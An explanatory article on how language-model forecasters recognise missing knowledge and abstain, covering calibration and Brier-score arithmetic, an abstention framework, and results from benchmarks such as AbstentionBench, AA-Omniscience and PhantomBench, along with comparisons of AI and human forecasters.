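# Knowing when not to forecast: how language models recognise missing knowledge, abstain, and detect questions outside their domain

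## What metacognition means for a forecasting model

Metacognition is a system's assessment of its own knowledge and its use of that assessment to decide what to do. The term comes from cognitive psychology, where it covers, for example, a student noticing that they haven't understood a chapter and deciding to reread it. Since about 2023, researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People now ask these models for forecasts, such as how likely a bill is to pass or a company is to go public this year. A model can produce a probability for any such question, even one it has no information about. A forecasting model with good metacognition would recognise those questions and treat them differently.

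### Monitoring and control

Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on language models in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of metacognition. Many authors use the word for any step in which a model reviews and revises its answer. Psychologists use it more specifically, for a loop of monitoring and control. Monitoring is the system's assessment of its own knowledge or answers, such as judging that a fact is missing or an answer is unreliable. Control is how the system acts on that assessment.

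Suppose someone asks a model whether a small mining company in Peru will open a second pit by June. The model writes "I have no data on this" and then states 85%. If the sentence is accurate, monitoring worked and control failed, because the model detected the gap in its knowledge but the gap did not affect its forecast. Without data, it had no grounds for 85%. It could have used the rate at which such companies meet such dates, or declined to answer. The opposite failure, which looks more reasonable, occurs when a model invents a press release about the second pit and states 85% because of it. Control worked, since the forecast followed from the model's assessment of what it knew, but monitoring failed because that assessment was wrong.

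The statement "I have no data on this" is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because the model might produce it out of habit on topics it knows well. To find out whether the statement is informative, someone has to check over many questions whether the model's forecasts are less accurate when it appears.

A model can assess a question and then fail to act on its assessment. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents (models that act on their own), logged the reasoning of 56 agents as they bet on World Cup matches through Polymarket, a prediction market. In 24% of bets, an agent went against the outcome that its own reasoning most supported. That figure probably overstates the problem, because betting against the favourite can make sense. If a team has a 60% chance of winning and the market price implies 75%, the better bet is against that team. Stronger evidence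 is that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money, with the same forecasts and capital, if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities.

### Cutoffs, questions and probabilities

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in January has no record of an election in March, and without a search tool it can only treat that election as still to come. Most forecasting systems have search, which supplies recent news about large subjects but often finds nothing about small ones, so the model still has little information about the Peruvian mine. The cutoff also matters for testing, since a model cannot have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after it.

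A forecasting question specifies a future event, a date, and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* contrasts a bad question, "Will 2027 be especially hot?", which has no agreed answer, with a good version, "Will NASA's GISTEMP data rank 2027 as the warmest year on record?", which specifies the data that will settle it. Even careful organisers write flawed questions fairly often. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the organisers of the spring 2026 bot tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, annulled 30 of 327 questions.

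A forecaster answers such a question with a probability, which is already a partial admission of ignorance. A forecaster who says 70% expects that in three cases out of ten the event won't happen. Why, then, would a forecaster need to admit anything more?

A single probability combines two kinds of uncertainty without showing how much comes from each. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world itself, and no amount of research removes it. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points to professional sport, where salary caps and draft systems exist to keep teams equal and results hard to predict. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the forecaster doesn't know, and more information would reduce it. A model might give 50% to both a fair coin and the second pit. Research can't improve the first forecast, but an hour with the company's filings might change the second to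 5%.

Nobody knows how much of the remaining uncertainty in ordinary forecasting questions can be removed. The same post discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on box office revenue. Reeves takes this as a hint that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, but Astral Codex Ten gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best humans.

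### Scoring a forecaster

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 80% of the events it gives an 80% chance occur. Discrimination is how well a score separates one group from another, whether or not the numbers are calibrated. Forecasts discriminate well when they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, and a confidence signal discriminates well when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, are especially good at discrimination. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters separated events from non-events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

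A model can have either property without the other. Take ten questions, five of which come true, and three invented models that forecast all ten:

| Model | Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibration error | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 90% on five, 70% on five | 5 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 80% on five, 20% on five | 4 of 5, then 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

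Model A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Model B separates the events perfectly but is very poorly calibrated. Model C is perfectly calibrated and discriminates fairly well.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

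Lower scores are better. For model C, eight forecasts miss by 0.2 and two miss by 0.8, so the score is $(8 \times 0.04 + 2 \times 0.64)/10 = 0.16$. The same formula shows how much the failure of control in the mining example worsens the score. If questions like that one resolve yes 30% of the time, a model that always answers 85% will average $0.3 \times 0.0225 + 0.7 \times 0.7225 \approx 0.51$. Always answering 30% would average 0.21, and even always answering 50% would average 0.25.

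A skill score is the proportional improvement over some named baseline:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline in the table forecasts the base rate, 50%, for every question and scores 0.25. Model C's skill is therefore $1 - 0.16/0.25 = 0.36$. A negative skill means that the model did worse than the baseline.

Expected calibration error sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast $\bar{p}_b$ and the share of events that happened $\bar{o}_b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts $n_b$ in it:

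$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{o}_b \rvert$$

Model B is off by 0.1 in its upper bin and 0.7 in its lower one, so its error is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.40$. Liu and colleagues note that the result depends on the choice of bins. A more basic weakness is that any model can score zero, as Model A does, by always forecasting the base rate.

It may look odd that A and B tie on the Brier score. The score splits into three parts: the squared calibration gap, minus the spread of the bins' actual frequencies around the overall rate, plus a constant for how uncertain the questions were. For A this comes to $0 - 0 + 0.25$, and for B to $0.25 - 0.25 + 0.25$. B's excellent sorting exactly pays for its bad numbers. In practice B is much the more valuable of the two. Someone with a long record of its forecasts could learn to read its 90% as "yes" and its 70% as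 "no", whereas A's forecasts contain nothing to recover. (Other metrics, such as AUROC, score the sorting alone.)

Two more quantities come in once a model may decline. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers, and selective risk is its average error on those:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{n_{\text{answered}}}{N}, \qquad \text{Selective risk} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{answered}}}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{answered}} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

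Declining questions helps only when the signal used to choose them identifies the bad forecasts. If model C declines two of its ten questions, its coverage is 80%. Its selective risk drops from 0.16 to 0.04 if those are the two on which it was badly wrong, but rises to 0.19 if they are two on which it did well.

This example has a complication that doesn't arise with factual questions. Model C is perfectly calibrated, so one of its five 80% forecasts should fail. A signal that could identify that failure in advance would make a better forecast, so it should already have gone into the probability. A monitor can more realistically identify a kind of question on which the model's probabilities are wrong, such as one where its 80% forecasts come true half the time. On those questions, a fallback should replace the model's forecast, such as a base rate, a market price, a statistical model or a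 person.

### Real or imitated metacognition

Researchers disagree on whether this behaviour counts as metacognition in a language model. Liu and colleagues describe a sceptical view, on which a model that writes "I'm not sure" is repeating a common pattern from its training text without assessing itself. Others answer that metacognition is a function that a system can perform without consciousness or introspection.

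The evidence in the survey is mixed. Models can sometimes detect a concept that experimenters have injected into their internal activations, which is hard to explain as copying phrases, but the ability is fragile. Marjanović and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not keep track of the length of its own reasoning. The results closest to forecasting come from Pavlovic, Cash and their colleagues. On some tasks, including predicting American football games, commercial models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's did, though such experiments tend to use fewer than 50 examples. Cash and colleagues also found that models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence afterwards to reflect how well they had done. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition.

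Researchers can test a forecaster without settling this dispute, because none of the formulas above depends on where a confidence number came from. It could come from something like introspection, a learned habit of hedging about obscure companies, or a separate program that counts search results. Its usefulness depends only on whether it separates good forecasts from bad ones on events that nobody could have known about. The dispute does matter for predicting how a model will do on new topics, because a habit learned from text might fail on topics where people seldom wrote about their doubts. Tests on new topics can check for this failure.

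### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as very good human ones on standard questions. A main source of evidence is ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, half the design uses "market" questions from prediction platforms, and half uses "dataset" questions that a program generates from databases on subjects such as conflicts and prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time.

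Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected within days. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment also suspected the models of relying on market prices, which ForecastBench includes with its market questions. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

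Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, followed up that suspicion by using the market price as the baseline. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none beat it after correction for multiple tests. This baseline is slightly harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price the forecasters saw. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a copy of it. Cassi and the superforecasters both did better. On the 57 market questions that have settled since 2024, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a skill score of about 0.17.

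That analysis compares how ForecastBench's own baseline models did on the same questions with and without the market price. On an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the price, and they would have been close to guessing on a question with no market. The stronger outside entries have no such paired test, so we don't know how far this holds for them.

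Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions in each season of its FutureEval tournament. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, put the professionals ahead by 0.26 points a question, or about 0.3% more probability on the right outcome. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI would pass its professionals only by mid-2027.

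The two-sided p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, so the gap is no evidence that either team was better. The teams may still differ, because a mean of 0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, and a true lead of about 6 points for either side would fit the result. The near-tie also doesn't extend to bots in general. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and that humans took the top four individual places.

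AI systems have also started to win open contests. One took first place in the Metaculus Cup on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. Robert de Neufville, who writes the newsletter Telling the Future and works with one of the competing AI companies, thought a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has changed his mind. He had, however, compared such tournament placings to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head tests.

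All of this concerns questions that settle within months and are typical of forecasting platforms. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several other kinds for which nobody has shown that the accuracy carries over. One kind is conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash changes if the Democrats win the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute tried these about a year earlier, and the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Another kind is long-range questions, because their answers take decades to arrive.

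The progress of AI is a third, and top forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among the misses. Some experts think these misses were one large correlated error that may not recur. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from a historical base rate and making small adjustments, works badly in this field. If the method is at fault, a forecaster with an excellent record on elections and interest rates could still have had no good basis for that 5%.

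## Sorting questions by what the model lacks

Before a forecaster can hold back on the right questions, someone has to say which ones those are. "I don't know" is a good answer to some questions and a poor one to others, depending on what is missing. The model may lack a fact, an up-to-date version of a fact, or evidence about a future event. Sometimes the question itself lacks something, such as a date. And sometimes nothing is missing at all, because the outcome is pure chance. The small mining company in Peru can supply an example of each:

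| What the model faces | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| A fact it never learned | In what year did the company open its first pit? | Look it up, or say "I don't know" |
| A fact that may have changed | Who is the chief executive? | Check, or give the last known name with its date |
| An event after the cutoff that has already happened | Did the company make a profit last quarter? | Look it up; without search, give a probability and say that the answer already exists |
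| An open event with useful evidence | Will a second pit open by June? (The model has the permits and the building schedule.) | Forecast |
| An open event with almost no evidence | Will a second pit open by June? (The model has found nothing.) | Give a base rate and label it as one, or decline |
| A false premise or missing terms | Will the company reopen its third pit? (It never had one.) Will output improve? | Point out the error, or ask for a measure and a date |
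| Pure chance | Will a fair coin land heads at the annual meeting? | Say 50% and do no research |

These labels depend on the forecaster as well as the question. The second pit appears twice because one model has the company's filings and the other doesn't. Anyone with a browser can look up last quarter's profit, but a model without search can only estimate it.

### A framework for abstention

*Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query. It counts a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. It considers reasons to abstain that arise from the query, the model's knowledge and human values.

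Each has a function that runs from 0 to 1. For a query $x$ and a draft response $y$, $a(x)$ is how answerable the query is, $c(x,y)$ is the model's confidence in the response, and $h$ is how well the query and response fit human values such as safety and privacy. The refusal function $r$ combines them:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any of } a, c, h \text{ is } 0 \\ 0 & \text{if all of them are } 1 \\ M(a,c,h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

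A value of 1 means full abstention and 0 means a full answer. The system's designer chooses $M$, which could be a weighted average or a set of thresholds.

This separates two of the cases in the table. The question about the third pit has a low $a$ because it has no correct answer. The question about the year of the first pit has a high $a$ but a low $c$, because the answer exists and the model doesn't have it.

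Forecasts fit this framework less well. Wen and colleagues say that a system should abstain when a query is beyond what any human or model could know. Taken literally, that means abstaining on every open question about the future, including a coin toss. The framework works better if $y$ is a probability rather than a predicted outcome. Then $a(x)$ measures whether the event is defined clearly enough to forecast, and $c(x,y)$ measures whether the probability is a good one. An answer of "50%" for a fair coin scores 1 on both, although nobody knows how the coin will land.

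### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a model gives 50% to a fair coin landing heads and 50% to Ana Torres beating Luis Vega in a small-town mayoral election. Its only information about the election is that there are two candidates. One of them is well ahead, and any resident who follows local politics would give that candidate a 90% chance, but the model has no information about which one it is.

The resident's probability for Torres is $\theta$. Given the model's information, $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, so the model's forecast is the average, 0.5. For the coin, everyone knows that $\theta$ is 0.5.

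If the model's beliefs about $\theta$ are calibrated, its expected Brier score splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The left side is the expected score from stating $p$ now. The term $\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$ is the expected score if the model first learned what the residents know, so it measures chance. The term $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ is the improvement from learning it, so it measures ignorance.

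| | Forecast | Expected Brier score | Part due to chance | Part due to ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Election | 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Calling the local newspaper would cut the expected score on the election from 0.25 to 0.09, but no call would lower it for the coin. The two forecasts look identical because $p$ is only the average of $\theta$ and doesn't show how widely the possible values of $\theta$ are spread.

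The problem is worst near 50%. The part due to ignorance can't exceed $p(1-p)$, so research can remove at most 0.02 when a calibrated forecast is 98%, but anywhere from 0 to 0.25 when it is 50%. To show where in that range a 50% forecast falls, the forecaster has to add something, such as "50%, but I expect to be near 10% or 90% once I've read the local press".

Nobody can observe $\theta$ for real questions, so the split between chance and ignorance is itself an estimate, and it depends on what anyone could find out in time. The split still matters for sorting questions, because ignorance is a reason to search, and perhaps to decline to forecast if the search finds nothing, while chance alone is never a reason to decline.

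### Can a forecaster always state the base rate?

One might argue that a forecaster never needs to abstain. If it knows nothing about an election, it can say how often similar candidates win. That is an honest answer, and probably better than the reader's own guess. If it can't think of a base rate either, it can say 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any yes-or-no question, whatever happens.

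Much of this is right, but choosing a base rate also takes knowledge. If the model knows only that two people are standing, the natural rate for Torres is 50%. If there are really five candidates, it might be 20%. If Torres is the sitting mayor, the relevant figure is how often sitting mayors win, which might be 80%. A model that knows nothing about the race can't choose between these. When events of the right kind happen with frequency $q$ and the forecaster states $r$, the expected Brier score is:

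$$q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $r = 0.2$ this comes to $0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$, about twice as bad as saying 50%.

Defaulting to 50% every time doesn't work either. If a forecaster gives each of five candidates a 50% chance of winning, its probabilities add up to 250%. If the question is whether a major earthquake will hit the town this month, a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who knows that the monthly rate is about one in a thousand can expect a score of about 0.001.

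Language models usually know that big earthquakes are rare and that sitting mayors tend to win, so base rates often work well for them. Base rates work badly when it's unclear what kind of event a question is about, which may explain why the top forecasters gave a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. They also don't apply when a question assumes something false, such as one about the reopening of a pit that never existed.

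So the argument shows that a forecaster can nearly always produce a number, but not that the number is enough by itself. If a forecaster says "About 30% of such projects open on time, and I know nothing about this one", the reader learns that an hour of research might change the answer. Given only "30%", the reader can't tell whether the forecaster has already done that research.

### Which unanswerable questions models notice

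*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models treat these kinds of question differently. Its 20 datasets, selected from a shortlist of 82 existing ones, contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting information. For example, they removed every detail about the patient from a set of medical questions and kept only the question itself.

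They gave these to 20 models. A further copy of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model did abstain. These are the results by type for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta:

| Type of question | What is wrong with it | Recall |
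|---|---|---|
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | 0.95 |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | 0.82 |
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer; includes future events | 0.79 |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | 0.73 |
| Underspecified context | Key details are missing | 0.69 |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | 0.53 |

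Larger models did little better. Average recall across the datasets was 0.66 for this model and 0.68 for a version with 50 times as many parameters. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reached 0.71. Declining an answerable question was rare on most of the datasets.

The low figure for false premises is a concern for forecasting because forecasting questions assume a lot. For example, "Will Torres win in May?" assumes that there is an election in May and that Torres is still a candidate.

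Kirichenko and colleagues also measured what happens when developers train a model to reason at length before answering. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Abstention recall before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.46 |
| s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.43 |

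Recall fell by 24 percentage points on average, while accuracy rose by three to five points. Recall fell even on maths and science problems, where the reasoning training should have helped most. The models often made up the missing details and used them to solve the problem.

Reasoning does not always have this effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 0.66, close to the 0.69 of the non-reasoning GPT-4o. Setting o1 to reason harder had no consistent effect. On the science questions, its recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the averages are a poor guide to how a model released in late 2026 will perform. The ranking of question types may last longer, but that is a guess.

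### Facts the model never learned

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures for facts that a model doesn't know. It describes a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One answer is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tool, and their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then marks each response as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$).

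The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The rate divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, so correct answers are left out. This makes it different from both the share of all questions that the model gets wrong and the share of its answers that are wrong.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much this matters. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, attempted 93.4% and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Per 1,000 questions, that is 672 correct answers, 238 wrong ones, 24 partially correct ones and 66 questions declined. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer fully correctly, $238/(238+24+66)$. But the model answered only 24% of all the questions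 wrongly, or about 25% of those it attempted.

The previous model, Claude Fable 5, had a much lower rate of 63.6%, but the two were about equally reliable. Fable 5 got 654 right per 1,000 and, by the same arithmetic, about 220 wrong. So the newer model had 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones. Both models had the same net score on the benchmark, which is right answers minus wrong answers, as a percentage of all questions.

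The company replaced this version in October with a harder one, having removed questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon comes next with 11% and has the highest net score, 54. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. From these numbers one can work out roughly how often each model was wrong:

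| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |

Fable 5.1 has more knowledge, but Carbon is much better at detecting gaps in its knowledge, or at least at acting on them. Carbon's behaviour could well be more useful in a system that can pass a question to a search tool or a person.

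A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, though. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. That score would have ranked fourth out of 36 when the benchmark launched in November 2025, because only three models scored above zero, the best of them at 4.8. The best score rose from 4.8 to 54 in about a year, on a harder set of questions, so the best models have become far better at some mixture of knowing facts and declining when they don't.

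### Things that don't exist

A model may have partial knowledge of facts such as the heating value of coal coke, which makes it hard to say whether it should have declined to answer. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this problem by asking about things they had made up. They broke real terms and names into parts and recombined them, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". Then they searched a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) and discarded any invention that appeared in it. That left 62,411 plausible inventions, including a "Dock Hill miners' strike".

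They asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. Any response other than abstaining counted as a hallucination. Their hallucination rate is a share of all questions asked, unlike Artificial Analysis's rate. Six small open models hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about existence and 33.4% of questions about meaning. Rates varied widely between models, with Llama 3.1 8B hallucinating on 7.3% of all questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%.

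The wording of the question made a big difference for some larger models too. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated an invented term as real 2.8% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 35% of the time when asked what it meant. For invented names of events and works, the rate was about 29% with either wording.

Jung and Gonen did not ask for forecasts, but a question like "Will the Dock Hill miners' strike end by March?" similarly assumes that the strike exists. A forecasting system could first check this assumption as a separate question. Web search would also help, since Jung and Gonen noticed that models with access to it often abstained correctly, probably because the search returned nothing. They point out that search helps less with real but rare things, because it returns a few results and the model fills in the missing details.

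Few people will ask about a strike that never happened, so rare concepts matter more in practice than invented ones. Jung and Gonen claim that a model's behaviour on invented concepts predicts its behaviour on rare ones. To check this, they used real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in the text collection and others that appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those on rare concepts, but at only 0.322 with those on common ones.

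This is decent evidence that a model that makes up answers about invented things will also make them up about obscure ones. Some of the correlation probably comes from a general tendency to abstain, because the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. But a general tendency should affect common concepts as well, and there the correlation was much weaker. The benchmark also can't predict whether a model is right to abstain, which is a more serious limit. Abstaining is always correct for an invented disease, but it may be a mistake for a rare real one if the model can answer correctly.

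In their tests, specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 hallucinated about half as often as the ordinary one on invented medical terms, but a legal version of Mistral 7B hallucinated 90% of the time on invented legal terms, against 64% for the original. A forecaster trained on one subject may therefore need its own test of whether it detects unfamiliar names in that subject. They also found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, which fits poorly with the idea that more reasoning makes models less likely to abstain.

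Abstaining didn't guarantee accuracy either. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had abstained and found false claims about related things in 11 of them.

### Outdated facts and the model's own cutoff

A model asked to name the mining company's chief executive should be more careful if its training cutoff was two years ago than if it was last month. To work out how old its information is, it needs today's date and at least a rough estimate of its cutoff.

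The stale questions in AbstentionBench come fairly close to testing this. Some come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts whose maintainers regularly update the answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the versions from 28 October and 18 December 2024, and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed in between. They chose the dates to suit the model with the latest cutoff but used the same labels for every model, so some questions labelled answerable had gone out of date for models with earlier cutoffs.

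A recall of 0.95 on stale questions may not reflect awareness of the cutoff, because a habit of hedging about anything recent would produce the same result. Some findings suggest that models have such a habit. In the Tülu 3 family, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made it more likely to abstain on time-sensitive questions whose answers hadn't changed. On FreshQA, models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to abstain less when the answer had changed, though one would hope that better knowledge would make them abstain more.

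Kirichenko and colleagues also tried standing instructions that raised abstention overall. These told every model that its knowledge ended in December 2023, so the improvement can't show that any model knew its own cutoff.

A more telling test would use similar facts that changed in different months, some before the model's cutoff and some after. If the model's hedging depended on the cutoff, it would start at about that month, whereas habitual hedging would be about equally common throughout. Until a model passes such a test, it's safer for the developer to include today's date and the cutoff in the instructions.

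### Open events

It is much harder to learn from these benchmarks whether a model can distinguish questions it could usefully forecast from those it couldn't. AA-Omniscience and PhantomBench have no questions about the future. AbstentionBench does, but it classes them as "answer unknown", so it always counts declining as correct. One example asks which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Qwen 2.5 32B replied that nobody has chosen a host yet, which Kirichenko and colleagues present as an appropriate abstention. That reply is sensible if the question is a request for a fact, but it is a poor forecast, because some countries are far more likely hosts than others and a forecaster could say so.

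The judging adds to the difficulty. The judge is instructed to count an expression of high uncertainty as abstaining, so "perhaps 20% for the United States, but nobody can know" would probably pass, as would a flat refusal. Some models had near-perfect recall on one dataset that includes future events, but they could have achieved this by hedging in the same way about an interest-rate decision with plenty of evidence, a mayoral race with none, and a coin toss.

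## Getting a confidence signal from the model

A forecasting system needs a confidence score that is higher on questions the model will answer well than on those it won't. A model that hedges the same way on every question doesn't provide one. Developers can ask the model for a score, read the probabilities of the words it produces, compare several of its answers to the same question, train a classifier on its internal state, or ask it to rate its confidence before it attempts the question.

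Researchers developed these methods for questions with right and wrong answers. If a model answers "Lima" and adds "90% confident", the 90% is the probability that "Lima" is right. The same applies to an open-ended forecast, such as who will be the mining company's chief executive on 30 June. In a yes-or-no forecast, however, the probability is itself the forecast. If the model gives a 30% chance that the second pit opens by June, neither outcome would show that the 30% was wrong. Confidence in that forecast is a separate quantity, roughly how little the 30% would change if the model had better information. Nearly all the evidence, including the most detailed evidence on forecasts, concerns answers that are right or wrong.

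The usual measure of a confidence signal is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

### Stated confidence

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes a few extra tokens and works with any model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that the company Eternis trained to forecast. Each question came with news articles and had a short answer, such as a name. Over 3,020 forecasts, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.758, so it sorted right answers from wrong ones fairly well. However, stated confidences above 50% were too high. Answers with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44%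 of the time. On questions from Al Jazeera, which differed in theme and format from the training questions, the AUROC fell to 0.587.

They also raised the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The share of answers that agreed with the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, but average confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy hardly changed either, so there was little reason for confidence to fall. The problem is that confidence was too high throughout, since accuracy was only about 37%.

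A stated probability could also have no connection to anything else the model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with nine models and 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used one prompt to get a probability, two to get a rough level of likelihood, and 13 to get a decision.

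Many of the decisions were equivalent. Suppose a model should screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least 33.3%. It should also accept a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, and it should screen when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. In general, a ratio of $r$ to 1 corresponds to a threshold of $1/(r+1)$.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number $z_i$, the "belief" about case $i$, drives all 16 responses. For a decision $a_{ij}$ on prompt $j$:

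$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_{ij}=1 \mid z_i) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z_i), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

If a language model's responses contradicted each other, no single inferred belief $z_i$ could predict them. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some responses correctly ordered the others in 80% to 95% of pairs of cases. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were less coherent, and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet.

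The stated probability lost the most predictive power in several of the weaker models on the scientific forecasting cases. Those cases are forecasts only in a loose sense, because the models predicted which of two groups in a survey experiment would have the higher average, and the experiments could predate the training cutoff. The test also measures coherence rather than accuracy, so a model that states 85% for the second pit and accepts every bet that 85% justifies will pass even if it has no information about the mine.

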